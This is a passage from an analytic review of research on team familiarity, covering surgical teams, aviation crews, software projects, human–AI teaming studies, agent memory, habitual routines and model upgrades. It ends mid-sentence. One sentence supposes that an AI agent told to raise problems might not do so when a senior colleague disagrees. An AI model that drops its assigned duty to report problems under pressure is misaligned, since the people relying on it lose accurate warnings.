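These results show that some of a surgeon's performance depends on the hospital, but not that it depends on particular partners. The data don't identify the other people in the operating room, and a surgeon who operates often at one hospital also learns its equipment, layout and routines. A busy surgeon may also have enough influence to get the best nurses. When Huckman and Pisano controlled for influence, measured by the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations, practice at the same hospital still had a clear benefit, but its effect no longer differed significantly from that of practice elsewhere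 (p = .13).

They also couldn't tell whether surgeons and staff had learned to work together or had suited one another from the start. The difference matters to anyone trying to give newcomers the same benefit through a written file. The file could describe the equipment, and perhaps how the nurses work, but it couldn't make incompatible people suit each other.

If the link is causal, the statewide benefit is modest. Huckman and Pisano calculated that moving every such surgeon's patients to the hospital where the surgeon operated most would affect about 1,400 patients a year and prevent about 12 of roughly 600 deaths.

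Shroyer and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger study of over 540,000 bypass operations in the United States, *Single Versus Multi-Center Surgeons' Risk-Adjusted Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Procedural Outcomes*. Surgeons who worked at one centre had 3% fewer deaths than expected from their patients' condition, a better ratio than surgeons who worked at several. But the two groups of surgeons may differ in other ways, so Huckman and Pisano's comparison of practice at the same hospital with practice elsewhere is better evidence of what familiarity adds.

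### Crews on their first day together

Huckman and Staats also report that 73% of commercial aviation incidents happen on a crew's first day of flying together. The figure almost certainly comes from a 1994 study by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The study covered 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 that investigators blamed at least partly on the crew. Investigators knew whether the captain and first officer were on their first day together in only 15 of these accidents, and in 11 of those 15 (73%) they were.

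The claim about "incidents" therefore covers only a small group of serious accidents involving crew error. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the 73% figure runs from about 48% to 89%. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1994), a letter to the aviation regulator about the study, also cautions that the 37 accidents aren't necessarily representative of all accidents and flights.

Even an exact figure would not tell us whether first days are dangerous, because that depends on how many flights such crews make. If *b* is the share of all flights on which the pilots are on their first day together, then:

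risk on the first day ÷ risk on later days = (11 ÷ *b*) ÷ (4 ÷ (1 − *b*))

Suppose every crew stays together for three days and flies equally often on each. First-day crews then make a third of all flights, and the risk on the first day is 5.5 times the risk on later days. If first-day crews make half of all flights, the risk is 2.75 times as high. If airlines form new crews so often that first-day crews make 73% of flights, the first day carries no extra risk. The sample is also small, so even in the three-day example, the interval for the 73% would allow a first-day risk from about 2 to 16 times as high.

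The NTSB compared delays on accident flights with delays on ordinary flights. Of the 31 accident flights with known timing, 55% were running late, while between 17% and 28% of ordinary flights at large airports in December departed late. The first-day figure needs a similar comparison with ordinary flights.

Inexperience could also explain part of any extra risk, because a new first officer has less practice at the job and is also more likely to be flying with a stranger. Of the 32 first officers whose time in the position was known, 17 were in their first year in that position at the airline.

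Huckman and Staats also mention a NASA study in which tired crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who didn't. They don't give the number of crews or the kinds of error. Fatigue and familiarity often occur together, since a crew that has flown together for several days may be both tired and used to one another. If familiarity made no difference, we would expect the tired crew to do worse. But recent practice could also explain the result, because a crew at the end of a trip has just flown for several days, while a rested crew may be returning from time off. A fairer test would swap pilots between tired crews, so that each flew with an equally tired stranger.

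### Whether familiarity causes the improvement

Huckman and Staats describe a surgeon who replaces a knee in 20 minutes, when most surgeons take one to two hours. He has two dedicated teams, including nurses who have worked with him for 18 years, and he says that few of his methods would be practical without them. But he also does more than 550 knee replacements a year. His productivity may have persuaded the hospital to let him keep his teams, and those nurses have also had 18 years of practice at knee replacements.

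Two problems affect the larger studies. If managers keep good teams together and break up bad ones, familiar teams will do better even if familiarity has no effect. And whenever two people do a project together, each also gains individual experience, which could itself improve their performance.

Selection seems to have been weaker at Wipro than in most companies. A staffing group chose the engineers, and project managers could reject someone, but interviewees said they rarely did. Wipro was short of staff, so people who finished a project together became available at about the same time and often ended up together again. Some of the variation in familiarity was therefore almost accidental. Staats also checked whether pairs were less likely to work together again after a project went badly, and found no significant evidence that they were. However, Wipro kept no record of rejections, so he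 couldn't examine them directly.

Shared practice is harder to rule out. Staats controlled for members' time in their roles, project complexity and the customer. Huckman and colleagues found no consistent link between years at the company and performance, which also makes it less likely that familiarity only reflects general experience. But Wipro staffed projects within business units that each specialised in an industry. Two engineers who had worked on three projects together may have learned a good deal about banking, for example, as well as about each other, and what they learned about banking would help them on any banking team.

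The radio experiments largely avoid both problems, because the experimenters decided who trained together and everyone practised the same task. But we can't infer from them how large the benefit would be on a six-month software project.

Together, the experiments and the Wipro records are good evidence that familiarity helps, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The Wipro figures could be too high because of selection and shared practice, or too low because they count pairs who barely spoke to each other.

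### What an agent could learn from a file

A company that adds a persistent agent to an established team could give it notes on every past project. Whether the notes would replace some of the missing familiarity depends on why familiarity helps.

Part of the benefit comes from knowing who knows what, which is the easiest part to write down. One Wipro manager said he had learned that a particular engineer was suited to technical work but not to dealing with customers. That lesson fits in one sentence and resembles the skill profiles that helped the radio builders. An AI agent that assigns work would need notes on who can handle what, while one that reviews code would gain more from a list of each programmer's common mistakes. People may be reluctant to write such frank notes about colleagues, especially if the colleagues can read them.

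Wipro also had a searchable database of written knowledge. strategy+business, a management magazine, describes a study of about 300 projects in which researchers tracked every click on it. Teams with access generally saved time and money, but the researchers did not find the same benefit for code quality. Teams that look things up may also be better organised to begin with. Staats suggests that profiles of members' experience in such a system could help colleagues who have worked together only at a distance, but he didn't test this.

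Only some of a team's communication habits are easy to record in a file. An agent can read that the team reports problems in a shared channel, or that the manager wants a warning before a deadline slips. What a colleague means by "nearly finished" is harder to record. One engineer told Staats that when people work in different offices, "You may not know exactly what he means when he emails you". A file of old messages might help if it also included what happened next, so the agent could see how often "nearly finished" had meant another week.

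A study of operating rooms gives some support to the idea that shared knowledge explains the benefit of having worked together. Patient Safety Learning's *Team member familiarity and team effectiveness in the operating room* (2024) reports that more familiar teams appeared more effective, and that a statistical analysis attributed the link to shared mental models. But the study measured perceived effectiveness, not patient outcomes, and people who like their team might rate everything about it highly.

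Trust depends on both members of a pair. If an agent reads in a file that Ana's estimates have been accurate on 18 of 20 projects, it has good reason to rely on her next one, but the file gives Ana no reason to rely on the agent. Even if the agent has a record of its own that she can check, she would still have to decide whether it applies to her work and to the current version of the model.

People are also more willing to speak up to a manager they have worked with before. A Wipro manager said that people in his teams tended to say yes even to tasks they knew they couldn't finish, but that those who had worked with him before were more open because "they know how I will react". If an agent took over his job, it could learn from his notes which engineers tend to agree too readily, but the engineers would not yet know how the agent responds to bad news, so they might go on saying yes.

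People can at least instruct an AI agent to raise problems from the first day, and it doesn't need to get comfortable with its colleagues first. But it might not follow that instruction when a senior colleague disagrees.

Familiarity develops between pairs of team members, and a file of notes informs only the member who reads it. In an AI–AI team, the designer can give every member a file about each of the others. If an agent with a full set of notes replaces Dev in Ana's team, it starts with information about Ana, Ben and Chloe, but they know no more about it than about any other newcomer. They could read a profile of it, but their confidence in the agent would probably still depend on working with it.

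## What changes when people work with the same AI teammate for weeks

Most studies of people working with AI end after one session. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 62 studies of human–AI collaboration in learning, in which one-shot designs dominated. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works chosen for their relevance to adaptive collaboration, and only 11 covered more than a single episode. Neither the people nor the AI adapted in 23 of the 50 works, one side adapted in 20, and both adapted in seven.

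Short studies also tend to leave out the practice and feedback people need to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies that compared people, AI, and the two together. In a typical study, participants did about 30 trials in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Such results describe how people work with an AI they have just started using, and are a poor guide to how they will work with it after several weeks.

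### Five weeks in a classroom

Nixon and colleagues followed 17 teams of undergraduates who solved problems in weekly text chats of about ten minutes. 48 students agreed to the use of their data. Each team included Alex Ivy, an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which joined in without being asked a question first and took about 30% of the turns.

Nine randomly chosen teams worked with a challenging version of the agent that asked what-if questions when members agreed too quickly. The other eight worked with a supportive version that invited quiet members to speak and pointed out contributions the group had ignored. The supportive agent could not propose solutions or judge ideas.

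From the first session, students used more social language in replies to the supportive agent, and the gap did not grow. Nixon and colleagues call this immediate adaptation, but the difference between the two roles is the least certain of their main results (p = .095). With so few teams, they could also have missed a gradual change.

Students rated the supportive agent less helpful in every session, by about one and a half standard deviations on average. Within each team, ratings rose in the weeks when the agent said more and fell when it said less. Students' trust in AI before the course predicted neither the level of their ratings nor how they changed. So students seem to have judged the agent on what they saw. But its behaviour was measured by how much it wrote, so the ratings show that students noticed when it wrote more, not necessarily that they judged its helpfulness well.

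Teams' views of their own collaboration changed most slowly. Teams with the supportive agent began with less favorable views than the others and ended with more favorable ones (p = .015), and their use of positive words in spoken reflections followed the same pattern. The agent may have gradually taught these teams to include everyone, or they may have bonded over a teammate that some students called an "annoying cheerleader". Teams that found the agent less helpful improved more (a correlation of .64), which fits the second explanation, but 17 teams are too few to separate this from the effect of the agent's role.

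Changes to the agent may also have contributed to the crossover. Nixon and colleagues revised both versions of the agent after the first session, and the supportive teams' low starting point comes from that session. The revision could have produced the crossover by helping one role more than the other, so the fact that it applied to both roles doesn't rule it out, as they argue it does. Their analysis covers four sessions, or about 40 minutes of chat, because they lost the third session to a technical fault and left out a sixth whose task prompt was much longer.

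The collaboration score averaged three survey questions and had a reliability of .64, a little below the .70 that researchers usually want. Every team had an agent, so the study can't show how teams of students alone would have changed. It also did not measure the quality of the teams' solutions.

Alex Ivy also had no memory of individual students from earlier weeks, so the experiment tests the effect of a persistent role, not of remembered history. This makes changes over time easier to interpret, because apart from the revision, they came from the people.

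### Two years in a software organisation

Xiao, Hu and colleagues interviewed 15 members of a software organisation in early 2023 and 10 of them again two years later for *AI Hasn't Fixed Teamwork, But It Shifted Collaborative Culture* (2025). The organisation assembles remote teams for short projects, so people often work with strangers. In 2023, the interviewees hoped AI would notice when a colleague had stopped contributing and would help repair poor communication. By 2025, they used it mostly for their own coding and writing, and the old problems remained. One technical architect said of AI's effect on teamwork, "I wouldn't say it really had a major impact".

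Their expectations of one another did change. An engineer said that a feature that once took about a day now took four hours, and that managers and teammates now expected that speed. His product manager could build a rough front end without waiting for an engineer. Using AI was normal, and people judged colleagues by whether they were open about it and could explain the result. Changes like these can make a team's directory of who can do what out of date even when nobody joins or leaves, because job titles no longer show what members can do.

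The interviews provide little evidence about a lasting AI teammate, since the people interviewed used AI as a personal tool in teams that kept changing. The tools also improved greatly between the two rounds of interviews, so the effects of more experience with AI are hard to separate from those of better AI. The same difficulty affects *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity*, a 2026 study of three teams at an IT consulting firm. It concluded that AI raised the value of each contribution but not the amount of work completed.

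### Repeated sessions with and without memory

An experiment can keep the model the same and vary only its memory. In *MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026), 19 people worked through three problems with an agent that kept notes on their preferences and three with one that didn't. Some people did only coding, while others did a mixture of writing, mathematics and coding.

| Tasks | Agent | Median turns, first session | Median turns, third session |
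|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | With memory | 8 | 6 |
| Coding | Without memory | 8 | 10 |
| Mixed | With memory | 6 | 4 |
| Mixed | Without memory | 8 | 8 |

By the third session, both kinds of task took four fewer turns with the agent that had memory than with the one that didn't. But in the mixed group, tasks already took two fewer turns in the first session, when the agent had nothing to remember. In the coding group, half the gap appeared because conversations with the agent without memory got longer. People were also more satisfied with the agent that had memory, though they said restating a preference worked better than relying on the agent to remember it.

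Each participant spent about 90 minutes in the study and followed preferences they had adopted for it. The study shows that notes can save people from repeating themselves, but it doesn't show that a partnership improves over weeks, and fewer turns don't guarantee better work.

Mehri and colleagues also simulated 100 users, each working through 20 problems in each of five subjects. With Llama-3.3-70B, memory raised the success rate from 41.8% to 46.4% and reduced users' corrections of the agent's style from 3.0 to 2.0 per session. With the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, memory lowered the success rate by one percentage point until the researchers trained the model to write better notes.

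These gains partly result from the simulation's design, because the artificial user ignores correct information if the agent presents it in the wrong style, whereas a real person might be annoyed and use it anyway. When Mehri and colleagues gave the agent a list of the user's preferences at the start, it did about as well as an agent that learned them through interaction, and sometimes slightly worse. The learned notes were sometimes richer, because they recorded when a preference applied and how to satisfy it. For three fixed preferences, a well-written file seems able to replace 20 sessions of history.

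A much longer case weakly supports the same conclusion. *Written by AI, Managed by AI* (2026) describes 391 consecutive sessions between one project owner and an AI. Before session 215, the logs often had titles such as "Severe Error Discovered". After the owner reorganised the project's records, the titles were all routine. The paper attributes the change to the new records rather than to accumulated experience, since more than 200 sessions of experience had not solved the problem. But those sessions may have taught the owner how to reorganise the records, and there was no second project for comparison.

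*AI*, an article from the University of Texas's McCombs business school, describes a simulation in which AI raised software teams' productivity to 12.5 times its starting level. Productivity began to fall after six months and three years later was only three times the starting level, partly because of a failure to communicate. The timing and size of the fall depend on the model's assumptions about how people and AI learn. The peak is also hard to reconcile with the smaller gain in Xiao and colleagues' study, where an engineer's day of work shrank to four hours.

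### When falling trust is an improvement

Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), in *AI-teaming*, reviewed earlier research and found that trust in AI teammates tends to decline over time, whereas trust in human teams builds. They attribute the decline to people overestimating the AI at first. If someone expects an agent to be right 95% of the time and it is right 75% of the time, their trust should fall as they learn its actual accuracy. People may expect less of a new human colleague at the start.

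Schmutz and colleagues also suggest that human–AI teams perform badly partly because people aren't used to working with AI. If both explanations are right, a team's performance could rise while its trust falls, because the person is learning what the agent can't do.

Experience with an AI agent can quickly replace people's first impressions of it. Becker, Spannagl and colleagues (2025), in *Performance rather than reputation affects humans’ trust towards an artificial agent*, told 253 people about an agent's reputation before they worked with it. Reputation influenced trust at first, but its effect disappeared once people saw how well the agent performed. This fits the classroom result that trust in AI before the course did not predict later ratings.

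People's trust in an AI teammate doesn't always follow its performance. In *CRiDiT* (2026), a small test with 15 sessions and 144 recorded steps, people's trust mostly didn't change when the machine got worse. One participant's trust rose sharply without a matching change in the system's estimate of its own trustworthiness. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey, found signs of growing over-reliance on AI for complex technical tasks.

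Whether trust rises or falls matters less than whether people trust the agent on the right tasks. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) measures this by comparing a team's results with what it could have achieved:

calibration gap = reward from trusting the right partner each time − reward the team earned

Suppose an agent and a person each check ten invoices and ten contracts. The agent gets nine invoices but only four contracts right, and the person gets seven of each right. With one rule for each kind of document, the pair can get at most 16 right, by using the agent's answers for invoices and the person's for contracts. The table compares four ways of using the agent against that maximum.

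| When the person follows the agent | Advice followed | Correct out of 20 | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 13 | 3 |
| On invoices only | 50% | 16 | 0 |
| On contracts only | 50% | 11 | 5 |
| Never | 0% | 14 | 2 |

Someone who starts by trusting the agent completely and then stops trusting it gets one more answer right. A second person, who learns to trust it only on invoices, gets three more right. A third person might get the same score as the second on a questionnaire about overall trust, even though one of them gets five more answers right than the other.

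Averages can hide differences in learning too. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) analyses 7,200 trials in which 240 people repeatedly reported what they expected of an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. It separates whether feedback changed a person's expectation from how much it changed. Without this distinction, a group in which half the people learn quickly and half never change their expectations could look like a group of slow learners.

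People also need to find out whether the agent was right. Across 74 studies, Berger and colleagues compared people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. When the AI explained its answers and participants learned the correct ones, the combination did about 0.30 standard deviations better. With explanations but no feedback, it did 0.31 worse. The first estimate is uncertain and could be below zero, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes. Still, an explanation seems more likely to help when people can check it against what happened. Someone who works with an agent for months but seldom learns whether its advice was good may become familiar with it without getting better at judging when to trust it.

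### Whether training speeds up the learning

Teams might not need to wait for all this experience. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (March 2026) investigates whether training can efficiently teach people the skills of human–agent teamwork. Earlier experiments suggest that training can teach some of these skills, though better teamwork hasn't always led to better results.

*The Impact of Training on Human-Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* (2021) studied 30 teams of three, each including a person playing an autonomous agent. Teams received coordination training, trust calibration training, or control training, then carried out missions in which things went wrong. According to Schmutz and colleagues, coordination training improved performance, especially in weaker teams. Teaching people about the agent's limits appeared to keep their expectations realistic and maintain their trust,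 which suggests that the usual fall in trust is partly avoidable.

Guided practice has had mixed results. In two pilot studies, Wu, Lange and colleagues (*Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, 2024) gave some players early guidance on when to use an AI's help. These players worked with the AI much more robustly than players who learned at their own pace, but did no better at the task. Lange, Zhang and colleagues (*Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, 2025) later studied a logistics task and again found more robust teamwork, but this time the guided teams also tended to score higher.

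In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) compared reading about an AI teammate with direct experience of it. Sixty people each flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft alongside an agent flying another. One group read a six-page document about the agent's decisions, strengths and weaknesses, a second had a practice round with the agent, and a third received only basic instructions. Everyone then played four rounds of four minutes.

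The group that read the document and the group that practised with the agent both developed sophisticated strategies sooner than the third group. One such strategy was to send the agent's aircraft to inspect dangerous targets, because it could take more damage. People who read the document adopted these strategies fastest but became too cautious to reach high scores. Those who practised with the agent took more risks and experimented more, though they reported understanding less about how it worked. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents with practice.

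A six-page document about the agent gave people a faster start than a short shared history with it did, but the shared history made them more willing to experiment. The agent followed fixed rules, which a document can describe almost completely, whereas a similar document about a language model would leave out much more.

Anthropic's *practical ways to get started*, part of a course on human–agent teams, advises companies to give an agent more freedom on one kind of task after it has done that task well several times in a row. It also suggests weekly reviews where people and agents discuss what needs to change. Extending trust task by task fits the invoice example, but several successes in a row are weak evidence that the agent is reliable if failures are rare and costly.

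### Keep, erase or swap

Mehri and colleagues come closest to measuring how much an agent's memory of a person helps, but their participants had no long history with the agent. A better experiment would have people work with one agent for six weeks on tasks with checkable results. The researchers would then make three copies of the agent that differ only in partner memory, meaning the notes about that person. The model, the instructions and the notes about the tasks would stay the same. One copy would keep its notes about the person, another would lose them, and the third would have notes about somebody else instead. These correspond to PeerMem's warm, cold and shuffled conditions, but with a human partner.

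The experiment would also need newcomers who had practised the same tasks for six weeks with a different agent. They would know the work but not this agent, and the agent would have no notes about them.

| Comparison | What the difference would show |
|---|---|
| Kept and erased | The value of the agent's notes about the person |
| Kept and swapped | Whether the notes must be about the right person |
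| Swapped and erased | Whether notes about someone else help or do harm |
| Erased, with an experienced partner, and a newcomer | What the person has learned about the agent |

Suppose experienced people score 80 with the agent's notes and 74 without them, while newcomers score 66. The notes would account for 6 points of the 14-point advantage, and the other 8 would come from what people had learned about the agent. A company could copy the notes into a new agent immediately, but a new employee would have to learn about the agent through training or experience.

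Researchers would need to measure performance soon after the change, because the agent would start rebuilding its notes. In Mehri and colleagues' simulations, people's effort and the length of conversations improved most in the first five sessions, so a test ten sessions later might show little difference even if the original notes had helped.

People may also react to being forgotten. Someone who realises the agent has lost six weeks of shared work might trust it less or start explaining everything from the beginning, and either could affect the score. The researchers could track this with the calibration gap for each kind of task and with two questionnaires from *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026). One measures how cooperative people found their partner during a particular task, and the other measures their sense of being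 a team, which may build up over repeated work. Both have versions for human partners, so the same experiment could include human pairs for comparison.

If each person tried all three copies, about 34 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two of them, assuming a person's scores with different copies correlate at .5. But using the copy with no memory of them might change how people treat the next one. Giving each person only one copy avoids this problem but requires about 64 people per condition, or 192 for the three versions of memory, plus the newcomers. The swapped notes should cover only working habits and come from people who have agreed to share them, since an agent might repeat what it reads.

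## When shared experience becomes a handicap

A team's shared knowledge helps only while it still applies. The work may change, or the team may lose touch with what others in its field are doing. Someone with different strengths may replace a colleague who leaves. If nobody notices the change, the team keeps using outdated knowledge.

### Routines that outlast their conditions

In January 1982, an Air Florida crew was preparing to take off from Washington in heavy snow. When the first officer reached the engine anti-ice system on the checklist, the captain answered "off". That was probably the right answer on most of their flights, which were in warmer weather. Ice then blocked sensors in the engines, so the instruments showed more thrust than the engines were producing. The aircraft hit a bridge soon after take-off, and 78 people died.

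Connie Gersick and Richard Hackman discuss this exchange in *Habitual routines in task-performing groups* (1990). They define a habitual routine as a similar response that a group gives repeatedly to one kind of situation, without choosing it over the alternatives. Routines save time because a crew doesn't have to debate every item on a checklist, but members may stop checking whether the situation has changed. Gersick and Hackman suggest that a group may reconsider a routine when it meets something new, fails, reaches a milestone, hears from an outsider or changes its own structure. The snow in Washington was new enough to be a reason to reconsider, but the crew didn't.

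Their paper offers a theory, and one crash isn't enough to test it. The crew also took off with snow on the wings and had little experience flying in winter, so two strangers might have made the same mistakes.

A much better test comes from professional video gaming. Clement and Balachandran (2026), in *Roadmap or Compass?*, studied players who were randomly assigned to temporary teams. Some teammates had played together before and others hadn't. The game occasionally changed without warning, so similar teams sometimes played a game they knew and sometimes one they didn't.

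The study distinguishes two kinds of shared experience. In a game such as Dota 2, where teams of five fight over a map, two players who spent a season in the same part of the map, timing every attack together, have tightly coupled experience. Two who played on the same team but mostly in different parts of the map have loosely coupled experience.

| Teammates' past experience together | Game they know | Game that has changed |
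|---|---|---|
| Tightly coupled | Better performance | Worse performance |
| Loosely coupled | Slightly better | Much better |

Clement and Balachandran argue that shared experience helps people communicate whether their work was tightly or loosely coupled, but tightly coupled work also leaves them with shared routines. When the game changes, those routines lead players to make moves that no longer work. Players whose past work was loosely coupled can still communicate easily and have less to unlearn.

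The random draw removes a problem in the Wipro studies, where managers might have kept good teams together. It doesn't remove every difference between the two kinds of pair, because nobody randomly assigned the players' roles in earlier seasons. The teams were also temporary. Old routines might hold back a permanent team for a few weeks until it replaced them, but the study can't show how long that would take.

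The result may explain why Huckman and Staats found no clear sign that software teams whose members had worked together more coped better when a customer changed the requirements. Their measure counted the projects two people had shared, regardless of how closely their work was linked. If some of that shared experience helped after a change and some of it hurt, the average effect could easily be near zero.

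Breaking up a team to get rid of its habits can also hurt performance. *Individual and collective performance deteriorate in a new team*, a study of professional Counter-Strike tournaments, found that when a player joined a new team, both the player's performance and the team's fell at first and then recovered slowly. Players who had joined more teams also performed worse, though that may be because teams are quicker to let weak players go.

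### Groups that stop looking outside

Engineers have long joked about laboratories that reject any idea "not invented here". *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) tested whether groups start doing this when their membership stays the same for too long. *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980) analysed the same data further and became a much-cited 1982 article.

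The study took place at the research and development facility of a large American corporation, with 345 engineers and scientists. Fifty of its 61 project groups supplied complete enough data. A group's age was the average time its current members had been in it, so an old project with new staff counted as young. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, staff listed everyone they had spoken to about work. Nine senior managers rated the projects they knew on a scale of 1 to 7.

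| Average time in the group | Groups | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 10 | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 10 | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 10 | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 10 | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 10 | 4.07 |

Katz and Allen also fitted a curve to the ratings, where *T* is the average time in the group in years:

performance = 4.89 × *T*^0.27 × *e*^(−0.10*T*)

The *T*^0.27 factor rises quickly and then levels off, as members learn to work together. The last factor shrinks by about 10% a year. The predicted rating peaks at 4.9 after 0.27 ÷ 0.10, or 2.7, years, then falls to 4.6 at five years and 3.9 at eight.

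The curve accounts for over 80% of the variation in the data it was fitted to. Katz and Allen had first smoothed the ratings by averaging neighbouring groups, which removes most of the scatter and so inflates that figure. In the raw ratings, the five age bands account for about 20% of the variation.

The ten oldest groups were rated 0.79 points lower than the 30 in the middle, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 1.3. That is a big difference on this scale, and none of the ten was rated above average. However, Katz chose the bands partly from the shape of the data, which makes such a gap easier to find.

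Three earlier studies had found a similar rise and fall, but with different peaks. Herbert Shepard (1956) put the peak at about 16 months, Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews (1966) at around four years, and Clagett Smith (1970) at three to four years. The rise and fall is therefore better supported than any particular time for breaking up a team.

Members of the oldest groups talked less with outside professionals, with other parts of the company such as marketing, and with one another. Katz and Allen had expected them to talk more among themselves. Katz suggests that people who know what to expect from each other have less need to talk, which is also how implicit coordination works. In a research group, though, fewer conversations may mean fewer new ideas.

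Once Katz controlled for communication, a group's age no longer had a detectable link with its performance. This fits the idea that isolation harmed performance, but the samples for each kind of work are tiny. In development projects, for example, Katz and Allen found a correlation of −.39 between group age and performance across 12 groups, with a 95% confidence interval of about −.79 to .24.

Katz ruled out some other explanations. Neither members' ages nor their years at the company accounted for the decline, and engineers from the longest-running groups later won promotion on the technical ladder at least as often as those from the middle groups (19% against 12%). But Katz didn't follow any group over time, and acknowledges that the data can't show how a group changes as it ages. Successful projects might finish and release their people while difficult ones drag on, in which case failure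 would keep groups together. The data are decent evidence that long-stable groups at this laboratory did worse, but weak evidence that stability was the reason.

The two papers also differ on the remedy. In April 1980, Katz and Allen reported that groups did best with a moderate spread in how long their members had served, which suggested replacing people gradually. By December, Katz had found that this pattern probably arose because older groups also tend to have a wider spread. No clear pattern remained with a measure that allowed for this.

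Adding a newcomer may not be enough to open up an isolated group. Engineers who had been in their group for less than five years communicated about as much as their longer-serving colleagues in groups of similar age, even when they had joined an old group.

Later research hasn't settled the matter. *Team familiarity* (Muskat, Anand and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the literature and found that most of it treats familiarity as good for performance and avoids discussing possible harm. It argues that familiarity suits routine work and might be less useful for innovation, but offers this as a question for future research.

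Some newer evidence supports them. Georgia Tech's *The Paradox of Familiarity* describes a study by Karthik Ramachandran, Necati Tereyagoglu and Murat Unal of 752 video games and the 13,230 people who made them. Familiarity among designers, who included writers and artists, was associated with 15.4% lower sales, while familiarity among coordinators, such as producers, was associated with 9.1% higher sales. Designers who knew each other well put fewer features into their games, which seemed to account for the lower sales.

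Familiarity among designers had the same negative effect when they had got to know each other in other roles. This makes it less likely that the effect arose just because designers who work together repeatedly were reusing old designs, as in sequels, which need fewer new features. But companies chose the teams for their own reasons, which could also have affected the results. The study's most useful suggestion is that familiarity may be too high for some members of a team but not for others.

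### When a member changes and the directory stays

Suppose Ana tests software, Ben looks after the database and Chloe designs the screens. Chloe leaves and Dev replaces her. Dev is better with databases than Ben, but Ben already has that job, so Dev designs screens. Everyone has a clear role, but Ben and Dev may be in the wrong ones.

Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, found this kind of problem in groups that lost only some of their members. The remaining members kept relying on the division of knowledge they had developed with their old colleagues. It no longer fitted the people in the group, which made the group less efficient and hurt its performance. In a further study, the researchers avoided the problem by telling the remaining members to think, before starting work, about what the group collectively knew.

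That remedy takes little effort, and it seems to work by making people examine the directory instead of just using it. It also suggests that the old members didn't lack information about the change. They could see that someone new had joined, but they carried on as before.

Replacing everyone creates different problems, and *The Effects of Manipulating Salience of Expertise and Membership Change*, a dissertation on transactive memory, describes several that could arise. Experts may stop concentrating on their subject because they don't know whether they are still the best at it in the new group. Members may all learn the same things because they don't know who the expert is. Or they may fail to defer to the expert when they need an answer. These problems all arise because the group has no shared directory of who knows what. A group that keeps some of its members can have a directory that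 is wrong but that its members still trust.

Some changes of membership may help a group. Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 groups of three to five people and found that groups that received a temporary guest performed better, as did groups with unplanned changes such as absences. A guest may make members explain what they usually leave unsaid. Because the guest soon leaves, the group doesn't have to reorganise its work around a new person.

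### An upgrade as a change of member

When a company upgrades the model behind an agent, the team gets something close to a new member with the old member's name, role and files. Ben knew that Dev and Chloe were different people, but after an upgrade, people may not know that anything has changed. In that case, none of Gersick and Hackman's occasions for rethinking a routine arises until something goes wrong.

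*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that an update to an AI adviser can make a team perform worse even when it makes the adviser more accurate overall. In the experiments, people worked with an adviser and learned when it tended to be wrong. The team did worse when the update introduced errors in cases where people had learned to trust the adviser.

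In an invented example, an agent processes 100 invoices, 80 domestic and 20 foreign. The old version gets every foreign invoice wrong, so its human partner has learned to check those and accept the rest. She corrects every error in the invoices she checks.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on foreign invoices | 20 | 5 |
| Errors on domestic invoices | 0 | 10 |
| Agent's correct answers | 80 | 85 |
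| Team's correct answers if the person checks only foreign invoices | 100 | 90 |

The agent now gets five more invoices right, but the team gets ten fewer right. Learning about the new version doesn't fully solve the problem, because the old version's errors, though more numerous, were easy to find. If the person switches to checking domestic invoices, the team gets 95 right, but she has to check 80 invoices instead of 20.

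Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Here that is 70 ÷ 80, or 87.5%. They also showed that developers can train a new version to avoid errors the old version didn't make, though this usually lowers accuracy somewhat. That may be worthwhile when people rely on the old pattern of errors, but less so if they check everything anyway or never learned the pattern.

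Updates to language models can also introduce new errors. In *MUSCLE* (2024), Jessica Echterhoff, Fartash Faghri and colleagues updated the base model under systems adapted to particular tasks. The updated systems got some cases wrong that the old ones had got right, even though the adaptation procedure hadn't changed. Extra training for compatibility reduced these reversals by up to 40%. The study compared models with each other, so it can't show how much the reversals would have hurt a person who knew the old version well.

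The best 2026 evidence on language-model teams is the PeerMem experiment, where old records seemed to do harm after information moved to different agents. The agents kept the same model, but an upgrade would change the model and leave the information where it was. An upgrade could therefore make records of agents' skills more out of date than records of which agent can open which database.

When all the agents on a team run on the same model, one upgrade can change every member at once, which seldom happens in human teams. The agents are then in effect new to each other, but each still has detailed notes about its colleagues from before the upgrade. People who meet for the first time know that they have a lot to find out. Upgraded agents may not realize this, because the notes may not be marked as out of date.

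### Dating, labelling and retesting memories

The most obvious precaution is to date each memory, so that old evidence can count for less. Suppose an agent has succeeded on 45 of 50 tasks, and an upgrade then lowers its success rate on this kind of work from 90% to 60%. A colleague succeeds 75% of the time. If the directory simply adds new results to old ones, the upgraded agent's recorded rate after *n* more tasks will, on average, be:

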